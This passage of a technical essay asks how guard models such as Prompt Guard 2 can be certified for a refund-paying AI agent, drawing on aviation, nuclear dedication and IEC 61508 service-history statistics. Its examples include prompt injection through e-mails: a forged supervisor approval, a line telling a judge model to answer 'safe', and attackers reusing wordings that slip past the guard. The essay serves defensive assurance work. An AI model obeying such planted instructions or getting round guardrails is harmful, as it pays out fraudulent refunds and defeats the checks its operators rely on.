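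| Failure mechanisms | That the integrator has found all the credible ones and dealt with them | Partly possible |
| Planning for use | The exact configuration and environment, and respect for the safety manual's assumptions | Possible, except that Meta provides a model card instead of a safety manual |

Writing the requirements takes little work and immediately exposes a gap between what the company needs and what the model was built to do. The company might begin with "flag every e-mail or attachment, in English or Polish, that contains text meant to make the agent pay a refund the order does not justify". It would then add figures for accuracy, speed and load, which the association expects in any such specification. But Meta built the model for the narrower task of finding attempts to override instructions, and did not evaluate it in Polish. The company can narrow its requirement to fit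 the model, but some other component then has to catch the forged note about a supervisor's approval.

Pre-existing software often does more than the new system needs. The integrator can remove the extra functions, disable them, isolate them, or test extensively to show that they do not interfere. In a guardrail library, a programmer can delete the code for guard models that the company doesn't use.

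Language models that act as judges, such as Granite Guardian, are harder to deal with because they can follow instructions. An attacker could try to exploit this by adding a line to the e-mail that tells the judge to answer "safe". Nobody can remove the ability to follow instructions, because the judge also needs it to apply its criterion. The company could only contain it, by giving the judge no tools and accepting only the permitted answers, and then test the judge with e-mails that contain such lines. Prompt Guard 2 is a better candidate here because it can only produce a label.

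The company can understand some of Prompt Guard 2's failure mechanisms but not others. The model accepts at most 512 tokens, so the company has to split a 2,000-token e-mail thread into segments, and a planted instruction could fall across a cut so that neither half looks suspicious. This failure is well understood, and overlapping the segments fixes it with little extra processing. If the segments are 500 tokens long and overlap by 100, at least one will contain the whole of any instruction of up to 100 tokens, and the thread takes five segments instead of four. But the model can also miss an instruction because it doesn't recognise the wording. The cause of that failure is somewhere in the weights, and the company cannot list in advance the wordings the model will miss.

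The hosted filter does worse than the guard model. The company cannot review any of the filter's code, and it cannot complete the planning because AWS does not identify the version in use.

### Public weights and code review

Reviewers read a program to find out what it will do with untested inputs. If a line in a boiler controller shuts off the fuel when the pressure exceeds 10 bar, the reviewer can see that it applies at both 10.1 bar and 50 bar.

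The software that runs Prompt Guard 2 includes ordinary code that turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and picks a label. A reviewer could check that code, but the same code could run a model trained to recognise restaurant reviews. The weights determine whether Prompt Guard 2 labels a sentence as a planted instruction or as harmless, and there are about 86 million of them, going by the model's name. A reviewer who read one per second would need more than two and a half years, and still wouldn't know which e-mails get through.

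Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. In a conventional program, testers count how many lines and branches their tests have run, then use the untested branches to decide where to look next. But a single e-mail runs nearly every line of a neural network's code, so the tests reach almost full coverage immediately and the figure means very little.

A supplier could reasonably argue that the rule about reviewing code doesn't apply to weights because they are data, but the association's checklist also covers configuration data. IEC 61508 provides for software configured by data. If that data implements a safety requirement, the checklist calls for the permitted range of each parameter and the authorised combinations. An engineer can specify these for a boiler's pressure limit, but nobody knows how to specify them for Prompt Guard 2's weights, because no requirement corresponds to any particular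 weight.

### Rebuilding the missing documents

In aviation, DO-178B allows developers to recreate a component's design documents from its source code when its records are missing or inadequate. This is called reverse engineering. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a report for the FAA, proposed a framework for doing it safely.

An engineer reads the source code and writes low-level requirements, which describe what each part of the code does. The engineer then works out the high-level requirements, which describe what the software is for, from the low-level ones and records which code implements which requirement. Reviews and tests then follow, as they would for new software.

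The main danger in reverse engineering is that the engineer may record a mistake in the code as a requirement, and the tests will then confirm that the software meets it. Romanski and colleagues therefore give a central role to subject matter experts, who know how the product ought to behave and can judge whether the code's behaviour is acceptable. In ordinary development, that knowledge comes in at the start, when someone writes the requirements, but in reverse engineering someone has to bring it in deliberately.

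For example, an engineer might turn the cut-off in Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library into the requirement "accept any text with a malicious probability below one half". The code would pass every test of that requirement, but an expert on guard models would notice that Meta's detection rate applies to a different cut-off.

The software case study in the FAA report concerns a run-time library for the programming language Ada. Compiled programs use the library's ready-made routines while they run. The source code was available under an open-source licence, but without the development records that certification requires. The company Verocel recreated those records, and the FAA approved the library for software up to level A on the Boeing 787. Romanski and colleagues later compared Verocel's work on part of the library with their own framework, found it consistent with the framework, and recommended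 a few improvements.

Two of the three authors worked for Verocel, so the comparison was not independent. The FAA's approval is stronger evidence. It means free software without development records can reach the highest level if someone pays to have the records written.

Some certifiers still distrust reverse engineering. DO-178B requires developers to derive low-level requirements from high-level ones, and Romanski and colleagues point out that developers who work in the opposite direction can't comply with that wording. In their survey, developers reported that certifiers had initially rejected fewer than 5% of reverse-engineered projects, but 18% of certifiers said they rejected any project that used the method. These figures are rough because only 162 people, less than 5% of those invited, answered the questions on software.

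The refund company could have its guardrail library reverse engineered in this way. For the guard model, it would need an explanation of how the network reaches its verdicts, which is what the research field of interpretability studies.

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier, so researchers might be able to explain more of how it works than they could for a large language model. Even so, a code reviewer needs an explanation complete enough to rule out dangerous behaviour on untested inputs. A partial explanation could help the company choose better tests, but it could not replace the review.

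### The unfinished aviation supplement

Aviation's standards bodies are writing a supplement to DO-178C with more detailed guidance on software that the developer bought or downloaded. The work began in 2019, when they asked whether their software standards suited drones. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, calls the supplement ED-337, and its American counterpart, RTCA, calls it DO-395. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024), the supplement should clarify how the existing standards already allow for commercial and open-source software.

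The committee split the work into two releases so that part could come out earlier. The first covers levels C and D, for software whose failure would have major or minor effects. The second adds levels A and B, where the effects would be catastrophic or hazardous.

Even the first release is late. Under the 2024 plan, the committee was to complete its final review in June of that year, but EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-337* (2025) invited comments on a draft until late March 2025. A list from the FAA (2025) mentions that the agency may revise its circular on airborne software in connection with the supplement. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) shows that the committee was still resolving comments in December 2025. The deliverables section of the March *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (RTCA, 2026) lists only one new standard, which concerns electronic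 maps and charts. In August 2026, EUROCAE's *COTS Open Source and Service History* still listed ED-337 as a draft, although the target date of 30 June had passed. The target for the second release is June 2027.

For guardrails, the split between levels matters more than the delay. At the December meeting, a committee member asked whether commercial software could be used for highly critical functions at all. The FAA and EASA representatives both said they needed more information. The FAA also wanted to see the finished supplement, and how industry used it, before deciding on levels A and B. The Ada library shows that an individual project can get commercial software accepted for highly critical functions, but its developers had readable source code.

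### Proposals for trained components

Several bodies have proposed other kinds of evidence for trained models. EASA calls its approach, set out in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, "learning assurance". The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data are accurate and represent those conditions, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. After training, the developer must show that the model performs well on new inputs and that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output. Finally, the developer repeats the checks on the version that will run on the aircraft, because converting a model for different hardware can change its behaviour.

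In November 2025, EASA followed this with a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have also been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aviation products that use machine learning. RTCA is at an earlier stage. After workshops in 2025, its members recommended several topic papers on machine learning (RTCA, 2026), and it has discussed with SAE how to avoid duplicating work.

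Learning assurance shifts the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. This suits a company that trains its own model, but the refund company downloaded a finished one without its training records. If it fine-tuned the model on its own e-mail, it would have full records of that last stage but none of the earlier training. A purchased model could satisfy this kind of rule only if the supplier kept the records and let someone examine them.

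For industry in general, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient. Class II covers technology for which those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. Class III covers technology for which engineers cannot identify such methods.

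A guard model would arguably be in Class II at best, because it faces attackers who choose their wording to defeat it. TR 5469 also describes using a conventional component to keep an AI component's behaviour within safe limits. In the refund agent, the missing check of the amount against the order could do this. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add such requirements.

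### Nuclear dedication and its four methods

Commercial-grade dedication, the nuclear industry's procedure, starts with a component's critical characteristics rather than its development history. Critical characteristics are the properties that the safety function depends on.

The Electric Power Research Institute's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) explains why American nuclear operators needed a procedure for accepting commercial equipment. Many suppliers had given up their nuclear quality programmes as the market shrank, and the remaining nuclear-grade products were expensive and had little operating history. The industry had developed the procedure, called commercial-grade dedication, in the late 1980s for mechanical and electrical parts, and the guideline extended it to digital equipment.

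The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the procedure. The purpose, according to NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), is to provide "reasonable assurance" that the item will perform its safety function. Arndt (2019), in *Dedication of Digital COT Components for Use in U.S. Nuclear Industry*, describes it in two stages. In the technical evaluation, engineers establish the item's safety function and working conditions, review the supplier's technical data, choose the critical characteristics and set a criterion for each. In the acceptance stage, they verify every critical characteristic by one or more of four methods:

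- **Special tests and inspections.** The buyer measures or tests the item itself.
- **Commercial-grade survey.** The buyer examines how the supplier controls quality.
- **Source verification.** The buyer checks the work at the supplier's premises while the supplier is producing the item.
- **Performance record.** The buyer relies on how the item, or other items from the same supplier, have performed in the past.

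For a circuit breaker, the critical characteristics might include its dimensions and the time it takes to open. A technician can measure both.

*COTS Digital Devices in Safety Critical Industries* (Butler, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) explains that dedication is a procedure for accepting an item and cannot change the item's design, so engineers have to establish separately that the design is right for the job. Even if the refund company verified perfectly that Prompt Guard 2 detects attempts to override instructions, it would still need something else to stop the forged approval.

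### Why testing cannot settle dependability

EPRI groups critical characteristics into physical, performance and dependability characteristics. Physical characteristics include size, part number and, for digital equipment, the software revision. Performance characteristics cover what the device must do and how fast, what it must not do, and how it behaves when something fails. For example, the buyer may require a particular output if the device loses power.

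Dependability includes reliability and what EPRI calls "built-in quality". Mechanical parts typically fail because of manufacturing defects, ageing or wear. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because of a design error that was there from the start, or a mismatch between the design and the application. Every copy has the same error. A test reveals the error only if its inputs trigger it, so a device can pass thousands of tests and still contain a dangerous fault.

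The buyer therefore has to look at how the supplier developed the software: who worked on it, how they reviewed it, how they controlled versions and how they dealt with reported problems. The buyer also looks for protective features in the design, such as a watchdog timer, which detects when a program has stopped responding. EPRI relies mainly on surveys and performance records for this assessment. Source verification cannot establish the built-in quality of existing software, because its development is already over. EPRI blamed most problems with digital equipment on buyers who treated devices as "black boxes".

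EPRI accepts that a product can be good enough even if its developers skipped some formal steps or documents. The buyer judges the product on several kinds of evidence. How much evidence the buyer needs depends on how complex the device is and how much harm its failure could do.

Butler and colleagues found that other countries also allow some substitution. In Finland, analysis or testing can make up for deficiencies in the design records. British operators must assess both the quality of the development and the results of checks independent of the manufacturer. For the highest safety class, these checks must include an independent review or analysis of the source code, but at lower classes access to the code is only occasionally desirable. A guard model could not meet the British requirement for the highest class, for the same reason that it fails Route 3S. For a less critical function,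 it might be acceptable without a code review.

Arndt, who worked for the NRC, notes that not all commercial digital equipment can be dedicated successfully. *Justification of Commercial Industrial Instrumentation and Control Equipment*, by Guerra, Arndt and colleagues, summarises guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency and advises rejecting, before the assessment begins, any device that is clearly too complex to justify. That guidance covers only digital devices with limited functions. A guard model is an odd case because its function is very limited (it returns one of two labels), but its internal workings are far harder to follow than those of a pressure sensor.

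### Critical characteristics of the refund agent's guard model

The table shows a possible dedication plan for Prompt Guard 2. The figures are only examples, and the company would set the limits according to how much harm a missed instruction can do.

| Type | Critical characteristic | Acceptance criterion | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Identity | The checksums of the weights, settings and text-conversion files match those of the tested copy | Inspection at every start |
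| Performance | Detection | The model misses at most one in ten planted instructions, in each language and attachment format the company accepts | Special test |
| Performance | False alarms | The model flags at most one in 100 harmless texts | Special test |
| Performance | Long texts | The model finds the same instruction at any position in a 2,000-token thread | Special test |
| Performance | Speed | A verdict arrives within one second at two e-mails per second | Special test |
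| Performance | Failure behaviour | An empty, damaged or unreadable file produces an error, and never "benign" | Special test |
| Dependability | Training and test data | Meta can show where its data came from and that it kept the two sets apart | Survey |
| Dependability | Control of changes | Every change gets a new version label, and Meta tells users about known weaknesses | Survey and performance record |
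| Dependability | Behaviour in use | Records from similar applications show an acceptable rate of misses | Performance record |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It is worth checking even if the product name looks right. Guerra and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may replace a device's analogue parts with digital ones and keep the same part number, since the device still does the same job. The buyer could then unknowingly install a component that can fail in new ways. The hosted filter fails this first row because the company has no file to check.

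The long-text test covers the model and the company's own code together. If the company split e-mails into segments without overlap, the test would show that the model misses instructions at certain positions. The test of failure behaviour also covers both, because the code that opens an attachment determines what happens when the attachment is damaged.

With ten planted instructions a day, the detection criterion allows the model to miss an average of one a day, or 365 a year. If the model checks one text for each of the agent's 10,000 daily actions, the false alarm criterion allows about 100 false alarms a day. Whether these limits are acceptable depends on the rest of the agent.

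The company can learn more about a guard model from testing than EPRI's warning suggests, at least when the target is this modest. A controller fault may appear only once in a million operations, but an afternoon of testing is enough to expose a model that misses one instruction in ten. The result holds only for attacks like those in the test, however. An attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every day, and the company's measured rate will then no longer apply. The dependability rows are supposed to cover this gap by showing how widely Meta looked for attacks and how it responds to new ones.

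Those are also the rows the company can't complete alone. Guerra and colleagues recommend checking whether the manufacturer is willing to cooperate before choosing a device, because the justification can't be completed without enough evidence. A nuclear operator can make its order conditional on access to the supplier's records, but the refund company pays Meta nothing and has no such leverage.

A specialist firm could conduct one survey for many customers. This already happens in the nuclear industry. Butler and colleagues describe how a third party can dedicate a product, sell it as nuclear grade and take on the regulatory duties that come with it. Arndt reports that by 2019 there was also a proposal to let operators rely on SIL certificates in place of their own surveys.

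Until someone surveys Meta, the company has only the first six rows. If the model passes them, the company could reasonably use it on refunds of up to 50 euros, which staff never approved individually, but would have no grounds to raise that limit to 500 euros. The performance record is the only dependability evidence the company could gather without Meta's help, by tracking what the model catches and misses in the company's own agent.

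## Using past service as evidence

A performance record seems to be the easiest evidence for the refund company to collect, because the agent runs every day and the guard model checks every e-mail. After a year without complaints, the company may feel that the model is reliable. Aviation and the process industries both accept such arguments in principle, but their conditions rule many of them out. The hardest condition for a guard model to meet is that somebody notices every failure.

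### Six conditions for service history

DO-178B lets a developer offer service history in place of some of the usual evidence. It defines service history as a continuous period in which the software runs in a known environment and its failures are recorded. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) explains how to judge such a history. It was written for the FAA, which published it as research, not policy.

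Under DO-178B, the argument depends on six things. The last column of the table applies them to Prompt Guard 2.

| Condition | What a reviewer wants to know | Prompt Guard 2 in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration control | Which version was running when each problem occurred | Easy, if the company also records its cut-off and the way it splits long texts |
| Problem reporting | Whether users reported every failure and someone recorded it | Very hard, because a miss looks like a correct "benign" |
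| Stability and maturity | Whether problems and changes have become rarer | The weights stay the same, but the attacks do not |
| Relevance of the environment | Whether the earlier use resembles the new one | Good for the company's own records, unknown for other users' |
| Error rates | How often the software failed, compared with a limit set in advance | Requires a count of all planted instructions, including the missed ones |
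| Impact of changes | Whether a modification makes the earlier history irrelevant | New weights or a new cut-off may restart the clock |

Problem reports tend to undercount failures, and Ferrell and Ferrell list several reasons. Some users never report anything. Others find a way around a problem and stop reporting it, and some suppliers don't ask for repeat reports of a fault they already know about. A supplier may also prioritise a harmless fault that annoys many customers over a dangerous one that affects few. With guardrails, this would favour work on false alarms, because customers will complain about a stuck refund but not about a planted instruction that got through.

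One question on the handbook's worksheet for reviewers is whether the product displays an error message when it fails, because some products carry on with wrong results. A guard model that misses an attack also carries on with a wrong result and displays no error message.

A good record can also mislead when the environment changes. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, including a routine that ran for 50 seconds to suit a launch sequence no longer in use. The routine caused an error that led the rocket to self-destruct. Engineers had designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft and to run for hours at a time. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, operators left it running for days to defend against Scud missiles. Its clock drifted, and it failed to intercept one.

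The refund company would take a similar risk if it moved its guard model from e-mail to live chat. An attacker may wait hours for an e-mail reply to see whether a wording works, but could try twenty wordings in a few minutes of chat.

The company also has to measure its experience in the right unit. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of software that is used only during landing, for which total flight time would greatly overstate the experience. Similarly, the refund agent takes 3.65 million actions a year, but only 3,650 of them test whether the guard model can catch a planted instruction.

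### No agreed minimum

Aviation has never had an agreed minimum length for a service history. A committee writing guidance for ground systems, such as those for air traffic control, discussed minimum periods that would increase with the severity of a failure. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, its members could not agree because the proposals came from software reliability, a field some people did not consider mature. DO-178B had similarly concluded that the available methods for estimating how likely errors were to remain after testing were not trustworthy enough for aircraft. A developer therefore has to propose a length and an acceptable error rate for each project and justify them to the certifier.

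Committees also tried to list which of DO-178B's 66 objectives service history could satisfy, but the lists never won general acceptance. Using software is a form of testing it, and about 60% of the objectives concern verification. But years of use provide no direct evidence of how the developers planned and wrote the software.

The committee behind ED-337 returned to service history more than twenty years later and again reached only partial agreement. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) requires it to write a separate report on the subject, recording where members agreed, where they did not, and what information they would need to reach agreement. RTCA expected the report by June 2025, but in August 2026 the joint group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2027.

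### The same inputs in the same proportions

The process industries have more specific rules. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, Route 2S (proven in use) referred software developers to requirements for complete systems, in a part of the standard that excludes software. IEC published a technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, in 2016 to fill the gap. It applies only to safety functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2. Among other things, the developer has to:

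- document every combination of inputs, sequence of operations and timing relation that will occur in the new use
- show that these combinations occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use
- show that the hardware and the pattern of demands are identical
- show that the documentation is complete
- analyse and test the software together with its hardware, and estimate how much confidence each test provides.

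The condition on relative frequency matters even if the software never changes. Suppose a guard model misses 1% of planted instructions in English and 10% in Polish. At an earlier customer, 5% of the planted instructions were in Polish, so the model missed 1.45% overall. At the refund company, 40% are in Polish, so the same model misses 4.6%.

No company could list every e-mail it will receive. IEC suggests that dividing the inputs into groups can help. This works for a boiler controller, because the software treats every pressure above the limit the same way. The refund company could group its e-mails by language, length and type of attachment, but a guard model may catch one planted instruction and miss another in the same group that differs by only a few words.

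The restriction to SIL 1 and SIL 2 is likely to end soon. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of the standard's software part incorporates the specification and extends it to systematic capability 3 and 4, the grades of design quality that go with SIL 3 and SIL 4. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. The extension probably won't help guard models much, since the draft that IEC circulated in 2025 leaves AI to guidance outside the standard.

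The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) describes the requirements as "very demanding" and lists the minimum records a user needs. The user must have a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. For the refund agent, a false alarm would usually be a safe failure and a miss would usually be a dangerous one. The user also needs records of hours in use and software revisions, evidence that the old and new applications are comparable, and evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality. The refund company probably has a log of blocked e-mails but few of the other required records.

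### How many demands are enough

The aviation committees could not agree on a minimum amount of past service, but one can be calculated statistically if the demands are independent and equally likely to cause a failure.

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. The guardrail handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.001, the chance of 4,603 successes in a row would be 0.999^4603, or just under 1%, and it would be lower still if p were higher. So after 4,603 demands without a failure, the company can say with 99% confidence that p is no more than 0.001.

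In general, the bound p holds with confidence C when (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of demands:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the number of demands required is roughly 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. The last column of the table shows how long the refund agent would take to reach that number at ten demands a day.

| Bound on the probability of failure | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence | Time for the 99% figure |
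|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 5 days |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 46 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | About 460 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | More than 12 years |

These four bounds are also the upper limits for SIL 1 to SIL 4, but only for safety functions that act at most once a year. IEC 61508 grades functions that act more often by dangerous failures per hour. The refund agent faces ten demands a day, so even a failure probability of 0.001 per demand means one failure every 100 days, or about 0.0004 per hour. The SIL 1 limit is 0.00001 per hour. The company would need 460,000 hours (more than 52 years) without a failure to demonstrate that rate at 99% confidence.

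In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) warn against treating a system that passes the test as if its failure probability were 0.001. There is still a 1% chance that the true value is higher, and the test gives no information about how much higher.

A single failure makes the test much longer, because the system then has to face 6,636 demands in total to support the same bound. In a nuclear plant, the developers would also have to correct the fault and decide how long to test the corrected version. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor software. By their method, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand has to pass another 5,635 after the correction. If it fails on the last demand of the test, it has to pass only 2,033 more.

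This method assumes that the correction doesn't introduce a serious new fault. A supplier that retrains a guard model to catch a missed attack can't assume this, because retraining may change its verdict on any text.

### The tests at Sizewell B

Engineers used this calculation for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its computer-based protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version of the system was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

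Littlewood and Wright appear to describe the same tests but don't name the reactor. They explain that the target could be fairly modest because the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system without software. They write that the utility volunteered the tests, independently of the licensing process, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo describe them as part of a programme that the nuclear regulator required.

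Bishop and Povyakalo list five assumptions in IEC 61508 about such tests. A reactor protection system meets them much more easily than the refund agent does.

| Assumption | Reactor protection system | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The test demands have the same distribution as the real ones | Engineers can identify the events that cause a demand and estimate how often each occurs | Attackers choose the demands |
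| The test runs are independent | The system resets after each shutdown | The guard model has no memory, but one attacker may send the same text many times |
| Somebody detects every failure | Every simulated event should end in a shutdown | Staff would have to check the e-mails that the model passed |
| There are more than 100 tests | Thousands | Eleven days of operation |
| No test fails | Developers correct any fault and start again | Unlikely for a long run, since guard models miss some attacks |

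The simulator also saved a great deal of time by presenting the protection system with more demands than it would meet in many lifetimes of the plant. The refund company could write thousands of planted instructions and run them in an afternoon, but it has nothing like the simulator to show that they represent what attackers will send.

### Criticism of the standard's advice

IEC 61508 gives its advice on these statistics in Annex D of Part 7, which is separate from the Annex D on safety manuals. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this advice "sparse and sometimes misleading". Assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to add up their operating hours, put the total into the formula and claim a SIL. This generally doesn't work, because the formula's conditions don't hold.

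One condition is that the new use must have exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate this with software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records don't include this combination, because nobody uses it in normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though all the other inputs match the records.

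A good record can also mislead when the software has a hidden dependence on its surroundings. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that the program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer. The refund company's guard model might similarly depend on a spam filter that removes the crudest attacks before they reach the agent. If the company changed e-mail provider, the guard model's record would look worse, or better if the new provider's filter were stricter.

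Annex D recommends the statistical approach particularly for operating systems. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, argues that this is close to infeasible. An operating system's actions at any moment can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so a single trial has to be a complete run from start-up to shutdown. The exact sequence of inputs in one run will almost never occur again, and nobody could show that future runs will have the same distribution as past runs.

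The mathematics fits a guard model better than it fits an operating system. Prompt Guard 2 classifies each text without reference to earlier ones, so every e-mail can count as a separate trial. Applying the mathematics to a judge model may take more care, because some language models generate words partly at random and can give different verdicts on the same text.

The advice is being revised. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of Part 7 gives Annex D new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on the edition closed in November 2026.

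### What 460 days would require

To show that its guard model fails on at most one demand in 1,000, the refund company would need about 460 days without a miss or a version change.

The company can keep a downloaded model unchanged for that long. The hosted filter has no version label, so the company would not know when to start counting again. If AWS changed the filter every three months, each version would face about 910 demands. Even with no failures, that would support a bound of only about 0.005.

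The company can't use the number of blocked e-mails as its count of demands, because most of them may be harmless. Somebody has to read the flagged texts and pick out the real attacks. At the false alarm rate in the company's dedication plan, the model would flag about 100 harmless texts a day and at most ten planted instructions. If the company counted every flag as a demand, it would reach 4,603 in about six weeks, with fewer than 500 real attacks among them.

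The company also has to find the misses among the thousands of texts that the model passed. It could compare every refund with the order afterwards, or have staff reread a sample of e-mails. If these checks find only a fraction d of the misses, the chance of noticing a failure on any one demand is p × d. A clean record of 4,603 demands then shows that p × d is at most 0.001. If the company finds half of the misses, the bound on p rises to 0.002. If it finds one in ten, the bound is 0.01, so more than a year of records is no better evidence than 46 days of records with perfect checks. The company would also have to know d, which it could estimate by planting test e-mails and counting how many its staff find.

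Repeated attacks reduce the amount of evidence further. If one person sends the same planted instruction to the company 200 times, the model will probably give the same verdict each time. The company has then learned about only one wording, so counting 200 demands would make its record look much stronger than it is.

The guard model is unlikely to last 460 days without a miss. A model that misses one planted instruction in 100 has about a 1% chance of getting through 459 demands without a miss. For a model that misses one in ten, the first miss will come after about a day, on average.

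A record that contains failures can still be useful if the target is modest. The dedication plan allows the model to miss one planted instruction in ten. If the company found 30 misses among 460 independent demands, the observed rate would be about 6.5%, and the company could claim with 99% confidence that the true rate was below 10%. Collecting that many demands would take about 46 days. They would supply the performance record that the dedication plan lacked, but only for the attacks that arrived during those weeks.

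### Download counts and customer lists

Suppliers often cite popularity instead. Meta's download count and AWS's customer stories may reassure buyers that others have found the product useful, but they aren't service history under DO-178B or IEC 61508.

A download count doesn't show how many demands the model received or how many it missed. An automated system may download the same file a hundred times, while a bank that checks millions of messages may download it once. Nobody knows which cut-off each user chose, or how many users tried the model briefly and deleted it.

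Even a reliable count of users would mostly cover irrelevant uses. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine software with 10,000 copies in use, only ten of them in applications similar to the proposed one. The developer can count only the experience from those ten. A guard model that screens a chatbot for insults may have run for years without processing an instruction hidden in an invoice.

To publish a usable record, a supplier would have to give the number of attacks and misses for each version and setting, describe the texts involved, and explain how it learned of the misses. The supplier of a hosted filter is best placed to do this, because it handles many customers' traffic. But it doesn't see whether a refund was justified, so it depends on reports from customers, who may also have overlooked the misses. Neither Meta's test results nor AWS's headline figure is such a record.

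### Attackers change the demands

The strongest reason to distrust a guard model's service history is that attackers can change the demands on purpose. At Sizewell B, the physics of the plant determines how often a pump fails, regardless of which events the software handles badly. An attacker looks for inputs the guard model handles badly and sends more of them.

Suppose the guard model gets through 4,603 demands without a miss. At ten demands a day, a failure probability of 0.001 means one miss every 100 days. Then somebody finds a wording that always works, and three of the next day's ten planted instructions use it. The model now misses three a day, which is 300 times the bound. The earlier record was accurate only for the attacks people were sending at the time.

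The standards offer little help with malicious actions. IEC (2026) states that the IEC 61508 series sets no requirements for them beyond the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards. Ladkin and Littlewood also leave security aside, but they note that an insider who knew how to trigger the maintenance mode could keep the software out of action almost continually.

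The objection is right about the detection rate. A clean record can't support a numerical bound on future misses unless the company has some reason to expect the same attacks. Many attackers may copy wordings already in circulation, and the record shows how well the model detects those, but the company doesn't know how many future attackers will do this. A poor record is more informative, because if the model missed 30 of 460 ordinary attacks, there is no reason to expect it to do better against people who study it.

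The objection doesn't rule out other uses of service history, such as estimating the false alarm rate. That rate depends mainly on how ordinary customers write, and they aren't trying to defeat the model. The company also has data on almost 10,000 harmless actions a day. If the true rate is 1% and the texts are reasonably independent, the rate measured in a single day will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it. Staff see the false alarms because each one leaves a refund on hold. The company still has to watch for changes in its own business, such as a product recall that brings in thousands of unusual e-mails.

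The company can also measure how reliably the hosted filter responds by logging every call and how long it took. It should count outages instead of failed calls, because a single outage can cause many failures. At 10,000 calls a day, a half-hour outage would cause about 200. The same logs show ordinary errors in the company's own software, such as an attachment that crashes the guardrail library. They also show whether the agent held the refund each time.

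For some software, an assessor can make a reliability claim that doesn't depend on which inputs the software receives. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a program without faults never fails, however often each input occurs. If an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail. Past service can strengthen predictions of reliability if conditions stay the same. Even if the assessor starts out only 50% confident that the program has no faults, a year without failures raises the chance of a second such year to more than 80% on the most pessimistic assumptions.

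Nobody could claim that a guard model has no faults, because it is bound to misjudge some texts. The claim is more plausible for the check that the refund agent lacks, which would compare the refund amount with the order. That check needs only a few lines of ordinary code, so a reviewer could become confident that it has no faults, and an attacker could not get past it by rewording an e-mail.

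## Measuring what a guardrail catches

The refund company's dedication plan allows the guard model to miss one planted instruction in ten. Published tests might show which products come close to that rate, and reading them is much quicker than collecting 46 days of records. But the tests are hard to compare because "coverage" has several different meanings in them, and many report an overall accuracy that doesn't show how many attacks got through.

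### Meanings of coverage

Suppliers often use "coverage" to mean the list of harms named in a guardrail's categories. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper by the makers of the guard model of the same name, compares the coverage of six guard models this way. All six have a tick for general safety risks, but only AprielGuard has one for jailbreaks of agents. A tick means that the designers had that kind of harm in mind, but it doesn't show how often the model detects it.

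Coverage can also mean the parts of an agent's activity that reach the guardrail. Besides the customer's message, these might include retrieved documents, tool calls, tool results and the order of events. ATBench, a benchmark described in *UniGuard* (2026), requires a guardrail to examine the whole run, because some failures don't show in the user's instruction. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, could not test Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on attacks that work through an agent's tools, because neither model can represent the list of available tools.

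Finally, coverage can mean the detection rate, the share of demands that the guardrail catches. The refund company needs all three kinds, and a gap in one reduces the value of the others. Suppose the hosted filter has a category for planted instructions and catches 90% of those it reads, but one in five arrives in an attachment that the company forgot to tag. The filter then catches 72% of all planted instructions.

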